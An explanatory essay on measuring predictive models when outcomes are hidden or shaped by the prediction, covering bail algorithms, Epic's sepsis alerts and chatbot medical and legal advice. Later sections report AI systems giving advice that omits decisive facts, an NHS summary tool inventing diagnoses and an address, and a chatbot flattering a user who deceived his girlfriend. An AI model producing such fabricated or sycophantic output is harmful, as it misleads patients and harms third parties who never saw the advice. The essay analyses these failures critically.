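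It is less clear how much of this comes from selective testing, because the two columns measure different outcomes in different patients. The paper gives 30-day events in both groups only for the Chongqing models, and the unstable-angina model there was already below chance among catheterised patients, at 0.402. One possible reason is that the Chongqing patients without unstable angina included many with heart attacks, so a model could have learned to give heart-attack ECGs low scores regardless of which patients the hospital tested. Treatment also affects the outcomes of catheterised patients, a complication that also arises with sepsis alerts. The 30-day events are an imperfect proxy too, since some patients have them for other reasons and some missed disease causes none. The results fit the proposed mechanism, and the simulation shows that it can work, but the results do not separate its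 effect from those of other causes.

The simulation also shows the limits of statistical correction. Giving more weight to tested patients whose ECGs resembled those of untested patients left the AUC at 0.378. Weights based on the true chance of testing, including symptoms the model was not given, raised it to 0.638. A real hospital could calculate those weights only if it had recorded why its doctors ordered each test. Schubert and colleagues also suggest training on forms of the disease that are visible on an ECG, as was done for the artery-blockage model.

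### Lenient and strict judges

Researchers have worked hardest on this problem in bail decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions.

Some judges release more defendants than others, and *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this difference to compare an algorithm with judges, in a method called contraction. For example, a lenient judge might release 900 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 150 reoffend, while a stricter judge with 1,000 similar defendants releases 800, of whom 110 reoffend. An algorithm then ranks the lenient judge's 900 by risk and "detains" the top 100, which matches the stricter judge's release rate. If 60 of those 100 had reoffended, 90 reoffenders would remain,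 20 fewer than under the stricter judge. Nobody has to guess an outcome, because the algorithm only detains people whose behaviour after release is on record.

The comparison assumes that the judges receive similar defendants, which random assignment of cases would ensure. It cannot test an algorithm that would release people whom even the lenient judge detained.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, estimated what an algorithm might achieve in bail decisions. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Both results require releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so they depend on assumptions about what those people would have done if released. If judges had noticed real signs of danger in court that were not recorded in the data, the gains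 would be smaller.

Later evidence reduces that worry but does not remove it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, so whatever those judges noticed in court did not improve their decisions overall.

Chen and colleagues show that differences between judges can sometimes reveal a model's error rate for all defendants, including those in jail. Their method requires that, among defendants with the same recorded details, those whose release depends most on which judge they get are neither riskier nor safer than the rest. They call this assumption overly strong. It would fail if, for example, all judges agreed about the most dangerous defendants and differed over the others.

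### When the experts agree

Comparing decision-makers doesn't help when they all decide the same way. For such cases, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose inferring the missing outcome from the agreement. If a case has almost no chance of acceptance, the model learns from it as though the bad outcome (or, in their application, the absence of abuse) were known.

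The researchers tested this method on data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decided which referrals to investigate, and the data showed only for those whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. The added labels made no difference to overall performance on the real data, probably because there were few referrals that workers could confidently be expected to reject. The method helped considerably on a second version of the data, but the researchers had altered the labels in that version so that confident rejections were always correct.

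That is also the assumption the method needs in practice. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) warn in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or bias, and that the observed data alone cannot show why they agree. If every call worker wrongly dismisses a certain kind of report, the model will learn to dismiss it too.

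Some researchers ask experts to estimate the missing outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose potential for recovery is unknown because of treatment decisions. It scores the model separately on known outcomes and on expert guesses, so readers can at least see how much of the result rests on expert opinion.

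### A range in place of a single figure

A more cautious researcher can report the full range of error rates that the data allow. In the invented hospital, the model flagged 50 of the 800 untested patients. If all 50 were ill and none of the other 750 were, sensitivity would be 105 out of 110, or 95%. If none of the 50 were ill and all of the other 750 were, it would be 55 out of 810, or 7%. This range requires no assumption about why doctors tested some patients and not others, but it is too wide to be much use to anyone deciding whether to buy the model.

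Assumptions narrow the range. If untested patients are no more likely to be ill than tested ones, at most 240 of them are ill, and the lower limit rises to 18%. To get a single figure, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, have to assume that among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether an outcome was recorded is unrelated to what it was. That assumption fails if doctors choose whom to test based on symptoms that aren't in the data. Liu, Molinari and Velez also point out that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and that an assessment of accuracy based only on observed outcomes may be wrong.

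### Testing at random

The hospital could instead randomly select some of the patients it would normally send home and test them anyway. Nobody would then have to model the doctors' reasons for testing some patients and not others. Every kind of patient must have some chance of being selected, and those selected must take the test. If many decline, the selection problem returns.

Testing 100 of the 800 at random would find about 5 ill patients, of whom the model had flagged perhaps 1. This would strongly suggest that 92% is too high, but five cases are too few for a precise estimate. About 95 people without the disease would also be tested, which may be acceptable for a blood test. For invasive tests, *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* notes that testing the whole population can be unethical, and a random sample exposes fewer people to the same risk. To economise,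 *Hidden Tails* (2026) suggests ranking hidden outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost.

The ethical problem is worse with bail. If a court released some defendants by lottery against its own judgement, some of them might hurt people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. But a court that never checks its decisions to detain may go on jailing people who would have done no harm, also without their consent. Restricting the lottery to defendants judges already disagree about would reduce the danger, but the court would still learn nothing about the people every judge detains.

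## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

In the early twentieth century, a doctor at a New York hospital was known for spotting typhoid in its early stages. He thought the appearance of the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt his patients' tongues before making his forecasts. The forecasts kept coming true because he was giving the patients typhoid with his hands. Hogarth and colleagues took the story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas.

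He could see what became of his patients, so his mistake had nothing to do with selective labels. Every case seemed to confirm his skill, but his examination did the damage. A forecast can do the same if people act on it. A bank that expects a firm to fail may call in its loan, and the firm then fails. Such a prediction is self-fulfilling. A prediction is self-defeating if people act on it and so prevent it from coming true.

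### More deaths and a better score

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients with a serious illness and treats them all. Of the 100 with a certain blood marker, 30 die, and of the 100 without it, 20 die. A model trained on these records classifies patients with the marker as high-risk. The hospital decides that treating them is futile and stops, and 60 of the next 100 patients with the marker die. Nothing changes for the patients without it.

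For a model that only sorts patients into high and low risk, AUC depends on how many of the dead and how many of the survivors it called high-risk:

AUC = ½ + ½ × (high-risk share of the dead − high-risk share of the survivors)

Before: ½ + ½ × (30/50 − 70/150) = 0.57

After: ½ + ½ × (60/80 − 40/120) = 0.71

Thirty more people have died, and a manager who monitors AUC will think the model has improved.

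In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) work out when using a prediction model harms patients even though the model still appears accurate. They assume that the treatment, the outcome and the one patient characteristic in the model each have two possible values, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and now chooses whom to treat by whether their predicted risk is above a threshold. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital withdraws it from the high-risk group, those patients do worse and the model's AUC rises. This happens regardless of how accurate the model was on the old records.

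The paper's example is palliative radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, a medical centre uses a model to predict survival and treats only the patients predicted to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the patients who benefit least. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner than before, which fits the model's prediction that they would have short survival.

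The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer, partly to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. Harm could go unnoticed even when the treatment did not work very differently in the two groups. They leave more realistic cases, such as models with many inputs or hospitals that already treated some patients and not others, to later work.

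### Why good calibration is not reassuring

A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% risk, 30% have the outcome. A calibration check would have exposed the problem in the invented hospital, where the model predicted 30 deaths among patients with the marker but 60 died.

However, van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, using it did not change the outcome it predicts. The model predicts a fixed death rate for each group. If the group's actual death rate matched that prediction both before and after deployment, it did not change. Either the hospital treated the group as it had before, or its changes to treatment had no effect on deaths.

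They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions, which is slightly too strong. If a hospital stopped an ineffective treatment, the death rate would stay the same, but patients would be spared the side effects. The proof also assumes that each group has its own score. When many kinds of patient share a score, some can do better and others worse while the average stays the same.

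Retraining can hide the problem. Suppose the invented hospital notices the poor calibration and retrains its model on the new records. The model now gives patients with the marker a 60% risk, which is correct for people who receive no treatment, so the hospital has even more reason to think they are beyond help. From then on the model is perfectly calibrated, even though 30 extra people die out of every 200.

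### Warnings that work

A second invented hospital treats nobody at first, and 40 of its 100 patients with the marker die, as do 10 of the 100 without it. Its model then flags patients with the marker, the hospital treats them, and only 12 of 100 die. The warnings have saved 28 lives, but AUC has fallen from 0.70 to 0.53. More of the alarms look false because 88 of the 100 flagged patients now survive, up from 60. If only 5 died, AUC would be 0.41 and the model would look worse than guessing.

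A manager who judged the model by its accuracy might well withdraw it. She would need to know which patients' treatment the hospital had changed to interpret the change in AUC. In the simple setting above, if the hospital changed the treatment of high-risk patients, a rise in AUC means harm and a fall means benefit. If it changed the treatment of low-risk patients, the reverse is true. In practice, AUC can also fall for unrelated reasons, for example because the model transfers badly to a new hospital.

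### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment improves survival, and doctors often begin it before they are sure of the diagnosis, so a prediction and its outcome can easily affect each other. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis during a hospital stay. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

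The early independent results were poor. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's model, well below what the company had reported. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it sent alerts for 18% of all patients. NHLBI also notes that Epic had defined sepsis by the treatment patients received, whereas the researchers used diagnostic criteria.

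*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Only 7.6% of the model's alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours. In half the visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

The alerts were live, so early treatment may have prevented sepsis in some patients and made correct warnings look false. But there is also a bias in the other direction, because a patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a blood culture. Ostermayer and colleagues acknowledge that an alert may have prompted those orders. A patient whose kidneys were failing for some other reason could then be counted as a sepsis case. Successful prevention would not explain the 3,180 visits in which patients had sepsis and no alert appeared.

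### Echoing the doctor's suspicion

Suppose a doctor notices at noon that a patient is confused and feverish. She suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The first version of Epic's model uses antibiotics as an input, so the patient's score rises, and an alert appears at 12:20. At 12:50 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The doctor already suspected sepsis before the alert, but the model appears to have predicted it half an hour early.

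*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came from cases like this. The study used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. It counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis) as signs that a doctor had recognised sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria. The table gives the model's AUC, its sensitivity and its positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are true.

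| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as among all patients, so a hospital could have done as well by flagging patients at random.

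Echoing doctors' orders may account for only part of the fall. A patient's record contains less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used no doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model.

The scoring method may also have lowered both models' measured performance. It used the highest score from each stay before the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while patients without it typically stayed for 86 hours, which gave them much longer to produce one high score.

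Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. An Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations using the same model with different workflows had reported that it improved patient outcomes. Both could be right, because an alert containing nothing new to a doctor might still prompt her to act sooner, although Kamran and colleagues cite one study in which patients did not receive antibiotics any faster.

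### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alarms were true.

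These figures exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count. Those patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The alerts were also live, so they may have affected both treatment and the recorded diagnosis, as in Houston.

Hospitals can avoid that second problem by running the model while hiding its scores from staff. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this for 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, and repeated Kamran's test. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, AUC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they excluded scores recorded after the first order for a blood culture or antibiotics. But the study dated the start of sepsis from the culture or antibiotics, so this comparison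 could hardly have shown a fall. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, AUC dropped to 0.75. The new version probably relies less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did, but it may still rely on them somewhat.

The choice of what to count as one prediction matters even more. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) also ran the new version silently, for 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area. AUC was 0.86 when calculated per stay and 0.62 when calculated per prediction. Nobody on the wards saw the scores, so the model cannot have prevented any sepsis, and the whole difference comes from the method of counting.

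The per-stay method takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never had it, the highest score of the whole stay. A doctor reading an alert does not know whether sepsis will begin in the next eight hours. The per-prediction method checks every hour whether a high score in the last two hours was followed by sepsis in the next eight. This method found 24 false alarms for every true one, compared with 6 by the per-stay method. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to limit alert fatigue. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later, correct ones.

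The 0.62 may not apply everywhere. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions for the next 12 hours and found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85. The four health systems they studied had trained the model on local records, while Tufts used Epic's general version.

### Giving the model to some wards and not others

None of these validation studies compared patients whose doctors received alerts with similar patients whose doctors did not, so they cannot show whether the alerts saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which randomly decides which caregivers can use the model and then compares the outcomes of the two groups of patients. In the first invented hospital, a trial with 200 patients in each group would have found about 80 deaths with the model and 50 without it, regardless of any change in AUC. Randomising doctors or wards is usually better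 than randomising patients, because a doctor who sees alerts for some patients may start treating the others differently.

Running the model silently in the group without alerts also helps. In the second invented hospital, 12 of 100 flagged patients would die where doctors saw the alerts and 40 of 100 where they did not. Researchers could then estimate that the alerts saved 28 of the 88 patients who appeared to be false alarms, although they could not identify which 28. They could also measure the model's accuracy in the silent group, where its predictions could not affect the outcome. The typhoid doctor could have discovered his mistake in a similar way, by not touching a randomly chosen half of his patients.

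A hospital that wants the model everywhere can still estimate its effect by switching it on ward by ward, in random order. Suppose deaths on the first wards fall from 10% to 8% after the switch. On the wards still waiting, they fall from 10% to 8.5% over the same months because the hospital has also introduced new hygiene rules. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the full two-percentage-point drop to the model, although the model accounts for only about half a point. Liu and colleagues mention a sepsis system whose before-and-after comparisons indicated lower mortality, but other changes over the same period could also explain such a drop. The order is random because the keenest wards would probably choose to go first, and they might have improved anyway. Once the last ward has switched, no wards without the model remain for comparison, so a staggered rollout can miss harm that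 takes years to appear.

Trials outside medicine show that the effect of a prediction depends on what people do with it. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-based advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. In another experiment, caseworkers randomly given access to a tool that recommended employment programmes largely ignored it. Such a trial provides little evidence about whether the recommendations were good.

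Trials also have to be large. Researchers would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to 9%. They would need more if they randomised whole wards, since patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. Calculating AUC from existing records is much cheaper. Van Amsterdam and colleagues looked at guidance from US and European medical regulators and found that the monitoring it described centred mostly on predictive performance.

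## Advice that is right in general and wrong for the case

Measures of predictive performance show how well a model does across many patients. Advice can do well on such a measure, and every sentence of it may be true, but it can still harm a patient who follows it if nobody mentioned a fact about her that makes it wrong in her case.

### Five true sentences

Suppose a woman of 68 tells a chatbot that it burns when she urinates and that she keeps needing to go. She asks what to take. She has some trimethoprim, an antibiotic, left over from an infection two years ago. Since then she has started taking methotrexate once a week for rheumatoid arthritis, but she doesn't mention it, because she sees no connection between her joints and her bladder. The chatbot gives this answer:

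| Sentence | In general | For her |
|---|---|---|
| These symptoms usually mean a urinary infection. | True | True |
| A short course of antibiotics clears up most of them. | True | True |
| Trimethoprim is a common choice. | True | Dangerous with methotrexate |
| Ibuprofen can ease the pain in the meantime. | True | Can raise the level of methotrexate in her blood |
| See a doctor if you develop a fever or back pain. | True | True, but these are not the signs of the main danger |

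Trimethoprim and methotrexate both interfere with folate, which the body needs to make blood cells. Together they can stop the bone marrow from making enough of these cells, and patients have died as a result. Early signs include mouth ulcers, a sore throat and bruising. The last sentence of the answer told her to watch for a kidney infection instead, so she may not connect the ulcers with the tablets.

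A pharmacist could check all five sentences against a reference book and find nothing wrong. To see the danger, she would have to know about the methotrexate, which the conversation never mentions. A developer reviewing saved conversations has the same difficulty. If 1 in 200 people who receive this answer take methotrexate, a developer who reads 50 of the conversations has a 78% chance of seeing none from those people. Even if the 50 include one, the developer won't be able to identify it, because it doesn't mention the drug.

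General advice about a legal deadline can do similar damage. A woman hit by a lorry in New York asks a chatbot how long she has to sue, and it tells her three years, the usual limit for injuries caused by negligence. But the lorry belonged to the city, so she generally has to notify the city within 90 days and sue within a year and 90 days. If she waits two years to see whether her back recovers, she will probably have lost her claim. The answer would also be wrong if the accident had happened in Tennessee, where the usual limit is one year.

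Fialkow (2026), a lawyer, argues in the newspaper column *AI and the problem of plausible answers* that chatbots have to assume facts they were not given and do not reliably say which ones. The legal answer assumed a private defendant. If the chatbot had added "if the lorry did not belong to a public body", the woman could have corrected the assumption, since she had probably seen the city's name on the door. A general warning to consult a professional would have been less useful. Fialkow thinks people stop noticing warnings that come with every answer.

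Fialkow suggests that users ask the chatbot which single fact, if wrong or incomplete, would change its conclusion. That question might well have brought up other medicines in the first example. But he also says it is unrealistic to expect people under stress to find the missing detail themselves, and someone who thinks the answer she got is complete has little reason to ask.

### Commission and omission

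If a chatbot invents a court case, a lawyer can search for it and find that it does not exist. To catch a misstated ruling, the lawyer has to read the case. Both are errors of commission, and both leave something on the page to compare with a source.

The missing warning about methotrexate is an error of omission. In *From Process to Evidence*, an analysis of New York's rules on legal AI, Williams (2026) argues that a reviewer cannot find such errors by reviewing the output, even in principle, because "nothing in the output points to what is absent". To find them, the reviewer has to redo the work that the tool was supposed to save.

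Williams gives the example of a filing that misses controlling authority, a decision the court has to follow. A New York judge he cites considers this a major problem in filings written with AI, which may ignore binding decisions of the state's Appellate Division. Such a filing might cite ten real cases from elsewhere and quote them all correctly. A lawyer who looks up all ten will find no mistake, and she will discover the binding decision that settles the matter against her client only if she researches the question herself.

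New York's model rule on AI in court filings requires a careful review, but the errors it names are fabricated cases, statutes and other material. A lawyer could satisfy that part of the rule and still miss the eleventh case. (In a contested lawsuit the other side has a reason to look for it. Someone who asks for advice and then decides not to sue has no opponent to do this for her.)

Lawyers can measure omissions when software searches a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit, because the set of documents is fixed and people can sample what the software rejected. Suppose it rejects 90,000 documents, and a lawyer reads 1,000 of them at random and finds 5 relevant ones. The software has probably missed about 450. Williams points out that omissions from a generated filing can't be measured this way, because there is no fixed set of arguments and authorities to sample.

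Williams's claim about review is slightly too strong if it means that only repeating all the work will help. A pharmacist with a standard checklist would ask about other medicines, allergies and kidney disease, which takes a minute and would have caught the methotrexate. But she would get that information from the patient, not from the chatbot's answer, which is his main point. A checklist also covers only the omissions someone expected.

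### Facts that the model had and did not use

The chatbot in the first example never learned about the methotrexate, but models can also fail to use a fact that the patient has told them. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving 38 models 2,756 cases from four online medical communities, two in English and two in Chinese, where verified doctors had replied. Another model scored each answer against criteria drawn from the doctor's reply. GPT-5.2, a predecessor of GPT-5.5, scored highest, with 39.2%.

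They then took the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of six models and used GPT-4.1 to describe why the answers had failed. The main causes were these:

| Cause of failure | Range across six models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored or failed to use details about the patient | 35–48% | 35% |
| Applied a guideline too broadly or rigidly | 22–32% | 28% |
| Missing, outdated or incorrect medical knowledge | 0–17% | 8% |
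| Invented facts, misclassification or wrongly blocked content | 0–6% | 0% |

For GPT-5.2, the first two causes account for 63% of these failures, and they are closely related. A model that recommends the standard drug for a disease without accounting for the patient's pregnancy has both neglected a detail and followed a guideline too rigidly. The categories probably overlap, because the percentages for all causes add up to well over 100 for two of the six models.

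Another result supports the view that the best model's main problem was not a lack of medical facts. When Yan and colleagues let the models retrieve medical literature before answering cases from January 2026, GPT-5.2's score rose only from 36.8% to 37.2%. Qwen3-14B, a weaker model, improved much more, from 8.7% to 15.5%.

The percentages in the table describe only each model's worst answers, fewer than 4% of the total, and the mix of causes may differ in ordinary answers. GPT-4.1 may also have misjudged some causes. Some cases were incomplete, because the researchers kept a case if another model estimated that the patient had supplied more than half of the facts needed to answer. Some apparent neglect may therefore have been guesswork about missing facts. The best models often failed to ask for such facts before giving advice.

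Yan and colleagues argue that bad cases cannot explain the low scores, because different models failed on different ones. But their measure of overlap averaged 0.24, which means that two models typically shared about 39 of their 100 worst cases, when chance alone would produce about 4. Many of these shared cases must have been difficult for several models, or unclear, or paired with a doctor's reply that a good answer need not match.

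### Members of the public with a chatbot

In practice a patient decides what to tell the chatbot and then what to do with its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this whole process in a randomised study led from Oxford. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as though the participant had the symptoms. Participants had to choose a level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that influenced their choice.

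One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3 and a third used Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the NHS's. Each group supplied 600 responses. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

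| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Better than people using the models | No significant difference |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a chatbot. This implies that the control group's success rate was no more than about 48%, so it did not do well either. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

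Models mentioned a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with users. Fewer than 34.5% of users then included a relevant condition in their final answer. Missing information explains part of the models' drop, but it cannot explain why users left out correct suggestions they had seen.

Users struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

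Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message gave only part of the information needed, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss. The models were also inconsistent. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

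Using simulated patients instead of people would have hidden much of this. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and its results on each scenario did not predict how real people did.

The study does not show whether real patients would do better or worse than its participants, who were not ill and had every relevant fact in the text in front of them. Real patients can describe what they feel, and they have more reason to take care over the answer. But they also have to remember their history and work out which parts matter, as the woman with the methotrexate failed to do.

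### Newer models and the first message

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models have improved a lot since. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing and lung problems. GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers and was the most consistent when asked again. But all three models sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, missed warning signs or made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk cases.

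That study gave the models prepared questions, so its results can be compared with the 94.9% for models alone, but not with the results for people using models. A better model may ask better questions and explain its suggestions more clearly, though researchers would have to study people using it to find out.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes a similar complaint about medical benchmarks. They usually give the model a case that someone has already organized, whereas a patient begins with whatever seems important to her. The paper calls this difference the preformulation gap. Doctors close it by taking a history, and the paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients to show how much the history contributes. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the one they finally accepted. Some of that agreement is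 due to the letter, whose author had presumably already questioned the patient.

### A false diagnosis enters the record

The woman with the infection knows that her advice came from a chatbot, but when someone saves an AI's output in a medical record, later readers may take it for an established fact.

Nolan (2025) reported such a case for Fortune in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. A healthy man in his twenties had gone to hospital in London with severe tonsillitis. Around the same time, an AI tool called Annie, made by Anima Health, produced a summary for his GP practice. The summary left out the tonsillitis and instead described chest pain and breathlessness, probably caused by heart disease, and a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, with a list of drugs and doses. It also gave an apparently invented address for the hospital, "456 Care Road, Health City".

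A staff member responsible for checking these summaries noticed the mistake and began to correct it. According to an NHS representative, the checker was then distracted and accidentally saved the original version. The man later received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the false entry. He worried briefly, then decided it must be an administrative mistake.

He happened to have a blood test booked for the next day. The nurse questioned the diagnosis, he told her he was not diabetic, and they looked through his history together. He then asked for his full records and found that the entry with the diabetes diagnosis was marked as generated by Annie.

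The error became harder to recognise at each stage. The checker knew that an AI had written the draft and had reason to compare it with the hospital's document. When the letter arrived, the patient could see only that the health service thought he had diabetes. A doctor who later found both the diagnosis and the invitation might have taken the invitation as support for the diagnosis, although both probably came from the same summary.

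The man was well placed to find the mistake because he was young and healthy and saw a nurse the day after he opened the letter. An NHS employee told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might not know there was a problem. A 70-year-old with several illnesses could easily believe that a doctor had once mentioned diabetes.

The false diabetes diagnosis also came to light because it prompted a letter. The omission of tonsillitis did not, and if the summary had left out a penicillin allergy, nothing would have happened until someone prescribed penicillin.

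The NHS representative called the case a one-off human error and said that a person must review every document before filing it. The employee replied that such errors are fairly inevitable if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. A hypothetical example supports the employee's point. If a practice processes 10,000 documents a year, 1% of the drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers miss 2% of those, the practice files two false records a year. Each looks like an isolated human slip, but halving the tool's error rate would reduce the number to one.

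### Error rates per sentence and per note

One case cannot show how often AI-written notes are wrong, and published rates are easy to misread because some count sentences and others count whole notes. If a share *p* of sentences contain something false, and errors fall independently, the share of notes with at least one false sentence is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

where *n* is the number of sentences in a note. If 1% of sentences are false and a note has 30 sentences, 26% of notes contain a false one. But errors may cluster, as they did in the summary that Annie wrote. If every bad note had ten false sentences, the same 1% would affect only 3% of notes. A hospital needs both figures, along with some measure of how serious the errors are.

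Omission rates need a different denominator: researchers have to measure them against the consultation, because the missing material isn't in the note. Suppose a consultation has 200 sentences and the note has 30. If the note omits something it should have kept from 3% of the consultation's sentences, and 1% of the note's own sentences are false, it will have six omissions and an average of 0.3 false sentences. Omissions are then twenty times as common as false sentences, although the percentage is only three times as high. A doctor can look for false sentences by checking the 30 in the note, but she has to go back through all 200 in the consultation to look for omissions.

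## Personal and management advice with no agreed outcome

A nurse could show that the diabetes diagnosis was false by going through the patient's history with him, but some personal advice cannot be checked this way. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job in Leeds for a better-paid one in London. It tells her to go, and she does. Three years later she earns more, rarely sees her parents and has separated from her partner. Even someone who knew all this could not say whether the advice was an error.

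One obstacle is that nobody sees what would have happened otherwise:

effect of moving = her life after moving − her life if she had stayed

A bank lacks repayment outcomes only for the applicants it refused. With personal and management advice, no one can observe what would have happened if the person had chosen differently, even when that person took the advice and reported back in full. For example, if a couple separates after following advice not to live in Leeds, they might have separated there too.

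Many other things also affect her life at the same time. Her salary may have risen because her industry grew, and the relationship may have suffered because her partner was ill. A randomised trial can average out such influences across hundreds of people, but it measures only the average effect. If advice to move leaves 50 people better off and 50 worse off by the same amount, the average effect will be zero, and the trial will not show which group any one person belongs to.

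Finally, people disagree about what a good result is. Say the woman scores the change in her career as +3 and the change in her family life as −2. If she gives her career a weight of *w* and her family the rest, the total is

3*w* − 2(1 − *w*) = 5*w* − 2

which is positive only if *w* is above 0.4. With a weight of 0.6 she would call the move a success, while her mother, with a weight of 0.2, would call it a mistake. The woman's own weight may change as well. After three years among ambitious colleagues she may care more about her career than she did when she asked, in which case her approval is partly a result of the advice.

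### People who never saw the advice

In one scenario that researchers gave chatbots, a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) quotes the reply, which called the user's actions "unconventional" but attributed them to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

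If a real user took that as permission to carry on, the girlfriend would suffer most of the harm. She might eventually discover the lie, but she would blame her partner, since she never saw the conversation. She could not rate the answer or correct what he had told the chatbot about her.

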